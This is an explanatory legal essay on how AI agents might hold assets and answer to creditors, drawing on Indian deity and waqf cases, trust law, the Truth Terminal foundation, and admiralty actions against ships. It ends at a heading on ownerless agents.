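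Judges mostly avoid deciding what a deity wants by asking whether its manager has looked after the property and the worship. They could just as sensibly ask whether an AI agent's manager had kept the fund intact and paid the agent's debts, without trying to establish what the agent wanted.

### The Banke Bihari temple's money

The dispute over the Banke Bihari temple in Vrindavan, a pilgrimage town, is about who can spend the deity's money, not whether a deity can own it. The temple receives billions of rupees in donations, and its bank deposits are in the deity's name. Its hereditary shebaits, the Goswamis, belong to two rival branches that have litigated on and off since 1938. The history below comes from the Supreme Court of India's order of 8 August 2025 in *Management Committee of Thakur Shree Bankey Bihari Ji Maharaj Temple*.

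| Date | Who controlled the temple or its money |
|---|---|
| 1939 | A committee of seven: each branch elected two members, and these four chose the other three |
| 2016 | The branches could not agree on the three, so a local civil judge had to approve important decisions |
| November 2023 | After a stampede killed two people, the High Court let the state redevelop the area, but at its own expense |
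| May 2025 | The Supreme Court let the state buy five acres with the deity's deposits, in the deity's name |
| August 2025 | The Supreme Court withdrew that permission and appointed a new committee |

The Supreme Court gave two reasons for withdrawing its May 2025 permission. It had granted the permission in a case about a different temple, without hearing the Goswamis, and the state had never appealed against the High Court's 2023 ruling.

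Under the May order, the deity would have owned the land that its money bought, but it would have exchanged cash for land in a redevelopment scheme that the state had designed. The temple's creditors would also have lost, because, like Kavita with her roof loan, they could not count on a sale of the deity's land. A rule that the assets must stay in the legal person's name therefore does not sufficiently protect the legal person or its creditors.

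The state had meanwhile issued an ordinance, an emergency law, to put the temple under a trust it created. The August order suspended that part of the ordinance until the High Court ruled on its validity. For the time being, it gave the temple to a committee chaired by a retired High Court judge, which included officials, an architect and four Goswamis. A next friend would not have been enough, because that role covers conducting a lawsuit, not running a temple. The deity pays the chairman 200,000 rupees a month from the temple's funds for this supervision.

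The dispute has continued under the new committee. LatestLaws' *SC refuses to alter Bankey Bihari Temple oversight* (2026) reports that the court declined to change the arrangement in April 2026. In August the committee complained that priests and their assistants were taking cash from worshippers beside the donation boxes and putting it in plastic bags, and that somebody had destroyed or covered the QR codes for online gifts. The Pioneer's *Every penny must reach temple* (2026) reports that the court ordered all donations to go into the boxes or straight to the treasury. The priests objected that the committee was buying property with temple funds.

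The priests may still have a share of the offerings, but the court held that the money must reach the deity first, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Devotees' Offerings Must Directly Reach Donation Box Or Online Treasury*. If the priests take their share at the door, nobody can check its size, and a creditor of the temple sees only what is left. Under an equivalent rule for an AI agent, customers would pay into the agent's own fund, and the operator would then draw profits from it and record each withdrawal.

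The case was still before the court on 8 December 2026, when Chief Justice Surya Kant criticised the Goswamis for past abuses and the harassment of pilgrims (Jain, 2026, *Banke Bihari Temple 'Misused And Abused' By Goswamis In Past; Pilgrims Harassed*). By then the temple had been under various forms of temporary supervision for ten years.

### Fundamental rights, and recognition abroad

The Sabarimala temple in Kerala used to exclude women between the ages of 10 and 50, on the ground that its deity, Ayyappa, is celibate. The Supreme Court struck down the exclusion in 2018, by four judges to one. One argument before the court was that Ayyappa himself had constitutional rights, including privacy and religious freedom, and that the women's entry would violate them. Justice Chandrachud rejected this argument. He wrote that deities have limited legal rights as juristic persons, but that constitutional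 rights do not follow from these, because the Constitution is concerned with the individual human being. Justice Nariman likewise read the guarantee of religious freedom to "all persons" as referring to natural persons.

Shrivastava and Tiwari (2021), in *Understanding The Misunderstood*, argue that both judges were wrong. The Constitution does not define "person", and the statute used to interpret it defines the word to include companies and associations. They think this definition can also cover deities because it is open-ended.

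The Constitution's wording allows a deity to count as a person, but it does not follow that a deity should have every right the Constitution gives to persons. A company can sensibly complain of an unfair tax, whereas it is hard to see what freedom of conscience would add for an idol whose worshippers already have that freedom. The Ayodhya judgment, which Chandrachud joined a year later, supports his approach because the court considered what purpose each right would serve. The question may still be open, since in 2019 the court referred wider questions from the Sabarimala case to a larger bench.

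The case is encouraging for AI agents. By 2018 Indian deities had owned land, owed debts and paid tax for generations, yet two Supreme Court judges still held that they had no fundamental right to religious freedom. A legislature that gave an agent's fund legal personality could cite this ruling if somebody later claimed free speech on the fund's behalf, though American courts might be less receptive, given their record with companies.

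AI agents also trade across borders, so it matters whether one country's courts will accept a legal person created under another country's law. The English case *Bumper Development* (1991) is a useful precedent. In 1976 a labourer in Pathur, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dug up a bronze of the god Shiva and sold it to a dealer. The company Bumper bought it in good faith in London in 1982, though the bronze came with a false provenance, and the police then seized it. The claimants included the ruined temple at Pathur and a stone emblem of Shiva that had stood in it.

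English law had no such legal persons, but the Court of Appeal let the temple sue because Indian law recognised it as one and English public policy did not prevent the suit. The temple won, and the bronze went back to India. The court named the temple as the claimant, not the god, because if the god owned the endowments, a lawsuit between two of the god's temples would have the same person on both sides.

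An AI company or fund that is a legal person under one country's law might be recognized in another, as the Pathur temple was, and by the same logic a foreign creditor should be able to sue it. But the temple had an appealing claim, the return of its property. A court might look harder at a foreign legal person that mainly protected its operator from local customers, and could refuse to recognize it on public policy grounds.

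### Idols in the argument about AI

In *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a 'juridical person'*, Ganguli (2024) uses the Ayodhya judgment to argue that patent law should treat AI systems as legal persons. Stephen Thaler had applied for patents in many countries, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Most patent offices and courts that ruled on the applications rejected them, and India's patent office objected in 2021 that DABUS was not a person. Ganguli answers that India's patent statute never requires an inventor to be human, and says only that "person" includes the government. Ganguli argues that if the Supreme Court could recognise a deity that had no deed, no shebait and no temple building, an Indian court could recognise an AI system as both inventor and applicant.

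Ganguli is right that the judgment does not require a legal person to think or to have a body. But the judges recognised legal persons to fill gaps in the law, and it is doubtful that there is a gap here. When Britain's Supreme Court rejected Thaler's case in 2023, it remarked that the result might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a tool.

Owning something is also different from having made it. Courts call a deity the owner of its temple, which does not imply that the deity built it. Similarly, companies own many patents, but in the United States and Australia only a human being can be the inventor. Making the AI system DABUS a juristic person would at most qualify it to hold a patent, and a human manager would then have to license the patent, pay the fees and account for the income. The argument for personhood works better for debts than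 for inventions, because an unpaid seller needs a defendant with assets, regardless of who had the idea.

S. M. Solaiman reaches the opposite conclusion in *Legal Personality of Robots, Corporations, Idols and Chimpanzees* (2017), which is mainly about industrial robots. Solaiman argues that a legal person must be able to exercise rights and perform duties, which companies and idols can do because human beings act for them, but robots cannot. Chimpanzees do not meet this test either. In 2014 an American court refused to free one from captivity, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

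The problem with Solaiman's argument is that an idol has less awareness than a robot, and much less than a chimpanzee. If having human representatives is enough to make an idol a legal person, it should also be enough for a fund that an AI agent trades with, provided that the fund has a manager. The argument therefore counts against making a robot a legal person on its own, but has little force against the arrangement that Hindu endowments use.

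Solaiman's other objection, that people who propose legal personality for robots want to relieve makers and users of liability, is harder to answer. Suppose an operator takes $300,000 in profit from an AI agent's shop and leaves $5,000 in the agent's fund, and the shop then sells heaters that cause $80,000 of damage. If only the fund is liable, the victims lose at least $75,000. Idol law has no ready remedy because the problem seldom arises there. Someone who endows a deity gives the property away for good, whereas the operator of an AI agent normally expects to keep the profits.

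## Property held on trust, with no new legal person

Indian courts protected temple land from its managers by treating the deity as the owner. In an English trust, the manager, called the trustee, owns the property but has to use it for somebody else's benefit or for a stated purpose. The trust is only a set of duties attached to the property, so nobody can sue it or sell anything to it.

The operator of an AI agent could therefore set money aside for the agent's debts without asking a legislature to create a new legal person. The operator would need a trustee willing to take responsibility for the software and a purpose that a court would enforce, both of which are hard to find.

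### The trustee owns, signs and is sued

Suppose Helen's brother leaves her a house and $60,000 to hold on trust for his young son, Sam. Helen is the legal owner of both. When the roof leaks, she hires a roofer for $15,000, and the contract is between the roofer and Helen. If she does not pay, the roofer can sue her and, under English law, take her own car and savings. Her liability is unlimited unless the contract limits it.

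Helen is not supposed to bear this cost in the end. In *Naaman v Jaken Properties Australia Pty Limited* (2025), the High Court of Australia restated the rule that a trustee may use the trust assets to meet expenses and debts properly incurred in running the trust. Helen can pay the roofer from the fund, or pay him herself and take the money back from it. This right, called the trustee's indemnity, ranks ahead of the beneficiaries' claims, so Sam gets what is left after the roofer is paid.

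The roofer has no claim of his own on the fund. If Helen is bankrupt, a court can let him use her indemnity to recover his $15,000 from the $60,000. But he gets only the right that she had. If the trust deed forbade the work, or if the leaking roof was on Helen's own house, she has no indemnity and he cannot reach the fund. A trustee who has taken money from the fund must ordinarily put it back before claiming an indemnity, so if Helen once stole from the fund, the roofer could lose money even though the repair was proper.

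Making honest inquiries protected Kavita, the temple's lender, even if a shebait lied to her. Such inquiries protect the roofer much less, but he can pursue Helen's own property without any special promise from her.

In *Investec Trust (Guernsey) Ltd v Glenalla Properties Ltd* (2018), the Privy Council held that a reasonably incurred debt stays within the trustee's indemnity, whatever the trustee later fails to do about it. The former trustees of a family trust owed money to companies that had gone into liquidation. Their successors tried to stop the companies from reaching the trust fund. They argued that the former trustees should have got rid of the debts during a refinancing in 2007, and that the debts had therefore become unreasonable.

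Few professionals would act as trustees if every contract put their own property at risk, so some legislatures have reduced the risk. In Jersey, an island with a large trust industry, a creditor who knows that he is dealing with a trustee can claim only against the trust property, under a provision that the Privy Council quotes in *Equity Trust (Jersey) Ltd v Halabi* (2022). West Virginia uses the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted. Under its section *Limitation on personal liability of trustee*, a trustee is not personally liable on a proper contract that discloses the trust, and is liable for harm done in running the trust only if personally at fault. The victim can still claim against the trust property by suing the trustee as trustee.

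| The order | England | Jersey | West Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper, and the seller knows about the trust | Trustee pays personally and reclaims from the fund | Fund only | Fund only, if the contract discloses the trust |
| Proper, and the seller does not know | Trustee pays personally and reclaims from the fund | Trustee pays personally and reclaims from the fund | Trustee personally, or the fund |
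| Improper | Trustee personally | Possibly nobody, if the seller knew about the trust | Trustee personally, and perhaps the fund |

Of the rules in the table, Jersey's can leave a seller worst off. Jersey relieved the trustee of personal liability but, as the Privy Council pointed out, did not let creditors sue the trust directly. They still have to use the trustee's indemnity. A seller who knew about the trust and filled an improper order may therefore have no claim on either the trustee's own money or the trust fund. West Virginia avoids this by protecting the trustee only on contracts the trustee properly entered into.

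### When the fund is short or has gone

In the Halabi case, the Privy Council decided by four judges to three that when a trust owes more than it has, its successive trustees' claims on the fund rank equally. A former trustee of the Ironzar II Trust had argued that its claim ranked ahead of later ones because it came first. Suppose a fund of $60,000 has to cover $100,000 of debts from its first trustee's time and $50,000 from its second's. If the two trustees rank equally, every creditor gets 40 cents on the dollar, so the earlier creditors share $40,000 and the later ones $20,000. If the earlier trustee ranks first, the later creditors get nothing. Equal ranking suits a business that changes trustees while it trades, because a new supplier would otherwise have to ask what every previous trustee still owed.

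A trustee can also transfer the trust assets to others before a creditor is paid. Anthony Naaman won a judgment for 3.4 million Australian dollars against JPG, a company that had been a trustee. JPG had retired in favour of Jaken, a company controlled by related people, and then went into liquidation. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court clarifies that corporate successor trustees do not owe fiduciary duties* (2025), Jaken moved 3.6 million dollars of trust assets to third parties, leaving too little to pay Naaman.

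The trial judge held that Jaken owed its predecessor a duty of loyalty not to destroy the indemnity, and had dishonestly breached that duty. The people who knowingly helped would therefore have had to compensate Naaman. The High Court held that no such duty existed. Four of its judges reasoned that an indemnity is a right to have the assets applied to a debt, and that this right can be enforced against whoever holds the assets but puts no personal duty of loyalty on the new trustee. A court can still protect the fund while a claim is pending.

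This is little help to someone who learns about the transfer a month later. An AI agent's trustee could move a cryptocurrency fund in seconds, usually before a creditor could get a freezing order from a judge. A trust deed or a statute could address this by barring any transfer to a new trustee who has not taken on the old trustee's debts.

### Somebody must be able to enforce it

Helen's trust works because Sam, or a next friend on his behalf, can take her to court. VanHofwegen recounts in *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham* that Ann Cracherode left the rest of her estate to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he chose. That gift had no beneficiary who could sue the bishop. Her next of kin, William Morice, asked the Court of Chancery to declare it invalid, and won. Sir William Grant, the judge who first heard the case, explained that "there must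 be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". If no one could make the bishop follow the terms, the money would in effect be his own.

The rule still applies to private purposes in England, according to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*. Charities are exempt because the Attorney General enforces their trusts on the public's behalf. Cracherode's gift did not qualify for this exemption because the bishop's discretion was wide enough to cover things that were not charitable. A trust to run an ordinary shop with an AI agent would not qualify either, although a trust for an agent to maintain a free medical library might.

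American legislatures made a further exception for pets. At common law a trust to look after a dog was unenforceable, because the dog could not sue and nobody else had the right to. In 2006 Pennsylvania became the 32nd state to change this. The official comment printed with *Trust for care of animal* (2006) explains that under section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, the person who sets up the trust can name someone to enforce it. If they do not, the court appoints someone. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint an enforcer or remove the current one.

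Suppose Rosa leaves $100,000 on trust for her dog, Biscuit, and names her neighbour as enforcer. The trustee owns the money and pays the vet. If he spends it on a holiday, the neighbour can sue him. If the court decides that Biscuit will never need more than $40,000, the other $60,000 goes to Rosa's heirs unless her deed provides otherwise. The trust works without giving the dog any rights. Section 409 of the Code extends the method to other private purposes, though under its model text such a trust can be enforced for no more than 21 years.

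The Cayman Islands offer a broader version, the STAR trust, named after the Special Trusts Alternative Regime in their trusts statute. Chambers' *STAR Trusts* explains that it can hold assets for people, purposes or both. Its beneficiaries, if it has any, cannot enforce it. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) describes a case in which the judge applied this rule to one such trust and treated the enforcer as the person responsible for enforcing it. The legal news site Mondaq reports that at least one trustee must be a licensed trust company, and that critics have doubted how effective enforcers are.

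Those doubts are reasonable, because enforcement depends on one person. In 2024 the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands confirmed that an enforcer can ask it to approve a momentous decision in advance. That support does not help if the enforcer does nothing, and the beneficiaries cannot act in his place.

### The mosque that sued for itself

Under the doctrine that Indian courts applied, the property of a waqf, a Muslim endowment, passes from human ownership to God. The manager, called the mutawali, can sell it only for proper purposes and needs a court's permission unless the deed allows the sale. The mutawali or a worshipper sues, and God is not a party to any lawsuit.

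In 1935 some Muslims in Lahore tried a different method, naming a mosque as a plaintiff. A donor had dedicated the Shahid Ganj mosque in 1722, but Sikhs had occupied the site since about 1762 and used it for their own shrine, and attempts to recover it in the 1850s had failed. On the night of 7 July 1935 the building was demolished, with at least the connivance of its Sikh custodians, and riots followed. Eighteen plaintiffs sued for a right to worship there and for an order to rebuild. The first plaintiff was the mosque itself, meaning the site and the building, which sued through a next friend.

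Under Indian law an owner lost land after twelve years of hostile possession by somebody else, and the Sikhs had occupied the site for more than 170. To get around this limit, the plaintiffs argued that the mosque was a juristic person and not property, so nobody could acquire it by occupying it. The deity's lawyers at Ayodhya later made the same argument about the birthplace. The plaintiffs also included children, whose time to sue had supposedly not run out.

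In *Masjid Shahid Ganj Mosque vs Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak* (1940), the Privy Council rejected all of this. Sir George Rankin expressed surprise that anyone would compare a building for prayer with a Hindu deity. He added that the comparison would not have saved the claim, because time limits applied to Hindu endowments too. The children's right to pray there was part of the waqf and ended with it. Rankin held that mosques could not sue or be sued as artificial persons in the courts of British India, but left open whether a Muslim institution might be a juristic person for some other purpose.

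His main reason was that an additional legal person was unnecessary. A gift to a mosque could take effect as a gift to its mutawali, and a human would have to receive and use the property in any case. Worshippers could already sue to recover land for the waqf. The Indian Supreme Court later used a similar test at Ayodhya when it refused to make the birthplace of Ram a legal person.

Rankin's test is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a new legal person for AI agents, because they must show what it would add if a trustee can hold the money, sign the contracts and appear in court. In the Hindu cases, legal personality stopped managers from claiming the land as theirs. Waqf law does the same by placing ownership with God, and trust law by letting a beneficiary or enforcer sue. A new person could also give creditors a direct claim on the fund, which most trust creditors lack, but West Virginia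 came close to that with one section of a statute. Rankin also accepted that in some circumstances a court could seize waqf property to satisfy a judgment.

### A trust to run an AI agent

An AI agent cannot be the trustee, because a trustee has to own the property and answer for it in court, and the law treats AI systems as objects. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert 2025, *Technology and Regulation*) accepts that software managing a portfolio may produce the same results as a human trustee. But a human trustee can pay for a breach of duty, while software cannot bear legal consequences unless an institution backs it.

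An AI agent also cannot be a beneficiary, because it cannot ask a court to make the trustee perform. Section 408 allows trusts for the care of animals but does not mention software. If Rosa left $100,000 "for the benefit of my AI assistant", the gift would probably fail for the same reason Cracherode's did, unless a court in a state with section 409 read it as a trust for the purpose of keeping the assistant running.

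A purpose trust is therefore the most likely form, though it is uncertain how a court would treat one set up for an AI agent. Suppose Lena has an AI agent that sells electric bicycles. She transfers $200,000, the stock and the shop's contracts to a licensed trust company. The deed states two purposes, to run the shop and to pay the people it owes or harms, and gives payment priority if the two conflict. The trust company owns the wallet, and the AI agent can spend up to $5,000 an order from it. Every order names the trustee. Lena can draw profits only while the fund stays above $200,000 after known claims. An enforcer with no ties to her reads the accounts and can sue the trustee.

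A supplier owed $4,000 sends the bill to the trust company. If a battery fire does $150,000 of damage, the victims can claim against the fund, and under West Virginia's rule the trust company's own money is at risk only if it was at fault, for example by ignoring a recall notice. If the fire does $500,000 of damage, the fund runs out with at least $300,000 unpaid, and the victims need insurance or a claim against Lena or the manufacturer. Under the English rule, the trust company could be liable for whatever the fund can't cover on the shop's contracts. Customers would prefer that rule, but few trust companies would take the job under it.

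The $5,000 limit is meant to protect the fund, but it could also defeat a seller's claim on it. If the AI agent orders $30,000 of parts, the trustee had no power to make the purchase and may have no indemnity for it. Without that indemnity, the seller's claim on the fund fails. Lena could program the wallet to block payments above the limit, but the agent could still promise a larger one by email. The deed would be safer if it let the fund pay for any order a seller accepted in good faith and made Lena repay the excess.

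The enforcer is the other weak point, because Lena would choose him and he would have little reason to challenge her over strangers' claims. The pet statutes let any person interested in the animal's welfare ask for a new enforcer, and an AI statute could give unpaid creditors the same right. But it should not copy the rule on surplus money. If a court returned "excess" funds to Lena in a quiet year, they would not be available to pay the victims of a fire the next year.

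### Truth Terminal's wallet

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, has already promised something similar for Truth Terminal, a chatbot he created in 2024 that posts jokes and manifestos on social media. According to the technology news outlet The Information, the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, somebody created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus in its honour, and the bot began promoting the coin. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reported for the BBC that the bot had made millions.

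The bot only produces text and does not control this money. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes a post in which Ayrey said he managed the wallet and would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar) designed to meet its needs". In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey said he also chooses among the bot's possible outputs, and he wondered what exactly "the agent" was.

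The entity is a non-profit foundation. According to Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*, a retelling of the BBC report, Ayrey is building it to give the bot safe and accountable autonomy until governments grant AI legal rights. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua calls it the Truth Collective, dates it to early 2025 and reports that it is to hold the bot's cryptocurrency and intellectual property until AI systems can own property and pay taxes.

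A foundation is usually a legal person, so the arrangement is closer to a Hindu endowment than to Helen's trust. The foundation would own the coins, its human managers would act for it, and anyone with a claim could sue it without a court having to decide Truth Terminal's legal status. Whether an outsider could hold the managers accountable would depend on the foundation's rules and where it is registered.

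Its purpose is less clear than feeding Biscuit. Ayrey asks the bot what it wants and tries to bring it about, but he also told the BBC that it has claimed to be sentient, a forest, a god and, at times, Ayrey himself. A judge could not hold a manager to wishes like these, so the deed would have to state purposes in ordinary terms, such as paying for servers and settling debts. It may also be a long time before the assets can be handed over as planned, once AI can own property, since some American states have legislated against it.

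### Developers as trustees

Baeyaert would instead use trust law to impose a trustee's duties on the people who build and deploy AI systems. They would have to manage the systems for users, consumers or the public, and not only for shareholders. They would also have to monitor the systems, plan for foreseeable risks and avoid exploiting personal data. Regulators could enforce these duties through licences and audits, and those who breached them would be liable. Baeyaert opposes full personhood for AI because developers could shift blame to the software, but is open to limited recognition provided that humans remain ultimately liable.

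The article treats a trust as an entity that can hold property and make contracts through its trustee. This obscures the point that matters most to creditors, which is that in common law the trustee holds the property, makes the contracts and is the person they sue. The proposal also conflicts with the principle from Morice v Bishop of Durham that somebody must be able to enforce a duty owed to the public at large. A company that owes loyalty to users, bystanders and shareholders together can defend almost any decision as loyal to one of them. Licensing would help, because the regulator could enforce the duty as the Attorney General does for charities.

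A developer who fulfills a duty of loyalty may still have no money to compensate victims. Baeyaert's other main recommendation, strict liability, would do more for the victims of Lena's battery fire. Whoever puts a hazardous system on the market would owe compensation without proof of fault, and an employer or platform that was well placed to supervise the system could be liable too. The victims could then sue Lena herself when the $200,000 ran out.

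## The ship as defendant

The victims of Lena's battery fire can sue her only if they can find her and a court has power over her. People injured by a ship often can find neither its owner nor a court with power over that owner. The ship may fly one country's flag, belong to a company in another and leave port before anyone knows who owns it. English law and the legal systems derived from it therefore allow a claim against the ship itself. Lawyers call this an action in rem, Latin for "against a thing", and call an ordinary lawsuit against a person or company an action in personam.

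Unlike a Hindu deity, a ship owns nothing. It belongs to its owner, and the master, or captain, runs it. A creditor who sues the ship relies on the value of the ship itself, which a court can sell.

### Arrest, release and sale

The ship has to be within the court's territory. A court officer called the marshal serves the claim on the ship and can arrest it, which means that nobody may move it. An arrest can happen overnight. On a Friday afternoon in June 2006, the shipping company Comandate Marine, which was in a dispute with Pan Australia Shipping, filed a claim against the *Boomerang I*, a ship that Pan was chartering. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Comandate Marine Corp v The Ship "Boomerang I"* (2006) noted that a marshal had arrested the ship in Fremantle early the next morning. The following Tuesday, a bench of the same court set the claim aside, so Pan soon had the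 ship back.

After a ship is arrested, its owner can choose whether to come to court and defend the claim. An owner who does so becomes personally liable for the whole claim, even if it exceeds the ship's value, but can then get the ship released by giving security, such as money paid into court, a bond or an insurer's written undertaking to pay the judgment. The claimant can then recover from the security instead of the ship.

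If the owner doesn't appear in court, the claimant can get a judgment against the ship alone, and the court sells it. According to *Bring the vessel to court* (Corcione, 2013), every outstanding claim against the ship then moves to the money from the sale. The mortgage lender, the crew and anyone else with a claim can seek a share. The buyer takes the ship free of its old debts, which makes people willing to pay a proper price for it.

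A maritime lien is a claim that attaches to a ship as soon as an event such as a collision gives rise to it, before anyone goes to court. It stays attached when the ship changes owners, even if the buyer paid full price and did not know about the collision. The creditor does not have to register the lien or take possession of the ship, but can lose it by waiting too long to enforce it. In English law, crews have liens for their wages, salvors for rescuing a ship, and the victims of a collision for the damage.

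Under English law, a fuel supplier has no maritime lien. Its claim binds the ship only once the supplier starts an action, so if the owner sells the ship first, the supplier has to pursue that owner instead. If the sale comes after the action has begun, the claim still binds the ship.

### When the ship is worth less than its debts

English courts usually pay the costs of the arrest and sale first, then maritime liens, then mortgages, then other claims. In the following example, a court sells a cargo ship called the *Marigold* for $5 million, and claims total $7.3 million.

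| Claim | Owed | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of arrest and sale | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Crew's wages (maritime lien) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Collision damage (maritime lien) | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Bank's mortgage | $4,000,000 | $2,300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Fuel supplier | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Total | $7,300,000 | $5,000,000 | $2,300,000 |

The bank and the fuel supplier can sue the owner for what they are still owed. If the owner is a company whose only asset was the *Marigold*, they will get nothing. The fuel supplier would have done better in the United States, where it would have had a maritime lien too.

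If the company had sold the *Marigold* to an innocent buyer a week before the arrest, the crew and the collision victim could still have arrested it, but the fuel supplier could not. The ranking therefore protects people who never agreed to lend the owner money, such as the collision victim, ahead of those who could have checked the owner's finances or asked for payment in advance.

### The American view: the ship as wrongdoer

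American judges have treated the ship as the party at fault. The leading case concerns the brig *Malek Adhel*, which left New York on 30 June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, carrying a cannon, pistols and daggers. Over the next seven weeks its captain, Joseph Nunez, attacked or stopped five other ships without excuse. When the brig reached Bahia in Brazil, the crew reported the attacks to the American consul, and a US warship seized it.

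In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a New York firm lost its brig because of the master's piratical attacks, although everybody accepted that the firm had known nothing about them. Justice Story wrote that the anti-piracy statute made no exception for innocent owners, and he thought this was nothing new because maritime law often treated the vessel as the offender. He quoted an earlier judge, who had answered the objection that a piece of wood cannot commit an offence by saying that a vessel "acts and speaks by the master". The owners kept their cargo because the statute did not mention cargo.

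The penalty in this case went to the government and the captors, so it compensated nobody. But Story also explained why a ship is liable for collisions, calling the ship "the best and surest pledge" for compensating the injured party.

In *The China*, decided in December 1868, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a collision. In July 1863 the British steamship *China*, leaving New York for Liverpool, hit and sank an American brig, the *Kentucky*. The only person at fault was the pilot, a local navigator whom New York law had compelled the master to take on board. The owners argued that it was unjust to make them pay for the mistakes of a man the state had forced on them.

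Justice Swayne accepted that the law had compelled the ship to take the pilot, but still held the ship liable. An employer pays for an employee's negligence because of their relationship. The ship's liability did not depend on such a relationship, because it came from older maritime law, under which the collision itself put a lien on the ship. Swayne added that a remedy against the pilot alone would often be worthless, because a pilot could not pay for a sunken ship.

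The result is harsh on the owners of the *China*, but somebody had to bear the loss, and the owners of the *Kentucky* had done nothing wrong and had no connection with the pilot. Both judgments also relied on something the owner had done. Story wrote that a shipowner implicitly accepts the penalties for the crew's misconduct, and Swayne wrote that the owners had chosen to send the *China* to New York. The ship could be liable even though its owners had done no wrong, but the owners still paid.

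An owner's identity can even be irrelevant. In *The Meteor*, an 1866 case about a vessel allegedly fitted out to attack a friendly nation, the Southern District of New York held that the suit was solely against the vessel, so it did not have to decide whether the claimants really owned it. The case is useful to anyone who wants to sue an AI agent with no known owner.

### The English view: the owner as defendant

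In 1987 a fire broke out on the *Indian Grace*, which was carrying munitions from Sweden to India. Fifty-one artillery shells went overboard, and India said heat had ruined the rest of the shells in the same hold. India sued the shipping company in an Indian court over the 51 shells. It also brought an action in rem in London for the whole loss, arresting another of the company's ships. According to Casemine's case summary, *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, India won about £7,200 on the first claim and sought about £2.6 million in the second.

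A British statute bars a second lawsuit on the same cause of action between the same parties. The trial judge let the London claim go ahead because its defendant was the ship, whereas the defendant in India had been the company. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed in *Republic of India v. India Steamship Co. Ltd. (The Indian Grace) (No.2)* (1998) and held that an action in rem is in reality against the owner. India's small judgment against the company therefore barred its large claim in London.

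Lord Steyn compared legal fictions to scaffolding, which a builder removes when the building is finished. For centuries the ordinary English courts tried to stop the Admiralty Court from hearing claims against people, and the Admiralty Court protected itself by insisting that its defendants were ships. After Parliament merged the courts in the 1870s, the fiction no longer served a purpose. On Steyn's account, arresting a ship is a way to make its owner come to court.

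A maritime lien binds even a later owner who had nothing to do with the collision. Teare, in *The Admiralty Action in Rem and the House of Lords*, makes this the main criticism of the judgment. If the action is really against the owner, it is hard to see why the seller's debt should be enforceable against an innocent buyer's ship. Lord Steyn acknowledged that liens were a separate and complex subject and did not address them.

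Courts elsewhere have been reluctant to follow Steyn. In *Comandate Marine Corp v Pan Australia Shipping Pty Ltd* (2006), a Federal Court of Australia case that arose from the dispute over the *Boomerang I*, Justice Allsop held that the action is against the ship until the owner comes to court. Stewart (2011) reports in *Characteristics of the Admiralty Action in rem* that courts in New Zealand and Singapore have also questioned or differed from Steyn's view.

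Allsop's best argument is practical. A creditor who arrests a ship does not know who else will claim a share of the sale money. The *Marigold*'s fuel supplier could win its case against the ship and receive nothing. If that judgment counted as a judgment against the owner, the supplier might also lose the right to sue the owner for the $600,000. Steyn is right that the owner is the person with something to lose, but creditors need claims against the ship to remain separate from claims against the owner.

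### Can a ship owe what its owner does not?

The disagreement also affects whether a debt exists. In 1893 the House of Lords held that a ship's master had no lien for certain expenses because he lacked authority to incur them on the owner's credit. Lord Watson went further, saying that no maritime lien could secure a sum that was not the owner's personal debt. In the United States, a ship can be liable for the negligence of anyone lawfully in possession of it, including a company that has only hired it.

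Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, argues that Watson's remark was unnecessary to the decision and that Australia, which adopted it as a general rule, should drop it. Cremean's worry that collisions would otherwise go unpunished seems exaggerated. As the Privy Council explained later in 1893, a lien arises if the original owner or the owner's servants were negligent, and it then binds later owners who were not negligent. In 1979 an English judge also allowed a lien for a collision caused by the crew of a company that had hired the ship. The rule mainly matters in cases like *The China*, where the person at fault did not work for anyone with an interest in the ship.

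For AI agents, the important case is an agent with no owner. If a claim against a thing depends on its owner's liability, the creditor of such an agent has no claim. The American doctrine would let the creditor collect from the agent's assets even if no person were liable for the debt. West opens *Arbitrations, Admiralty actions in rem and the arrest of ships* with the old objection that a fiction is a poor reason to take one man's property for another man's wrong. That objection would not apply to assets with no owner, because the court would not be taking anybody's property.

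A country can also allow ships to be arrested without treating them as defendants. Corcione notes that French law has no action in rem and treats a ship as part of its owner's property. Creditors can have the ship arrested even for debts unrelated to shipping. This remedy is in some respects wider than the English one, but the owner must owe the creditors money.

### Why arrest works for ships

Ships are unusually suitable for arrest. A cargo ship is worth millions, a marshal can board it, and it can only be in one port at a time. States keep registers of ships, their owners and their mortgages, and a large merchant ship has an identification number that stays with the hull through any change of name, flag or owner. An idle ship also loses money every day, so its owner has a strong reason to come to court or settle.

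An arrested ship often does not have to be sold because an insurer will give security for the claim. Most large merchant ships are insured through mutual clubs, whose shipowner members pay into a common fund that covers claims against any of them, such as for collisions or damaged cargo. After India arrested the sister ship of the *Indian Grace*, the owner's club gave security and the ship was free to leave. Claimants usually accept a club's security because the club is easier to find than a company that owns one ship, and much more likely to have money.

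The remedy can still fail. A sunken ship gives creditors no security, and a ship that never visits a country with a sympathetic court may never be arrested. The *Marigold*'s creditors had no insurer to pay the mortgage or the fuel bill, because a liability club does not cover such ordinary debts. A seller left unpaid by an AI agent would have the same problem unless the insurance specifically covered unpaid bills.

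### Leibo's ownerless AI agent

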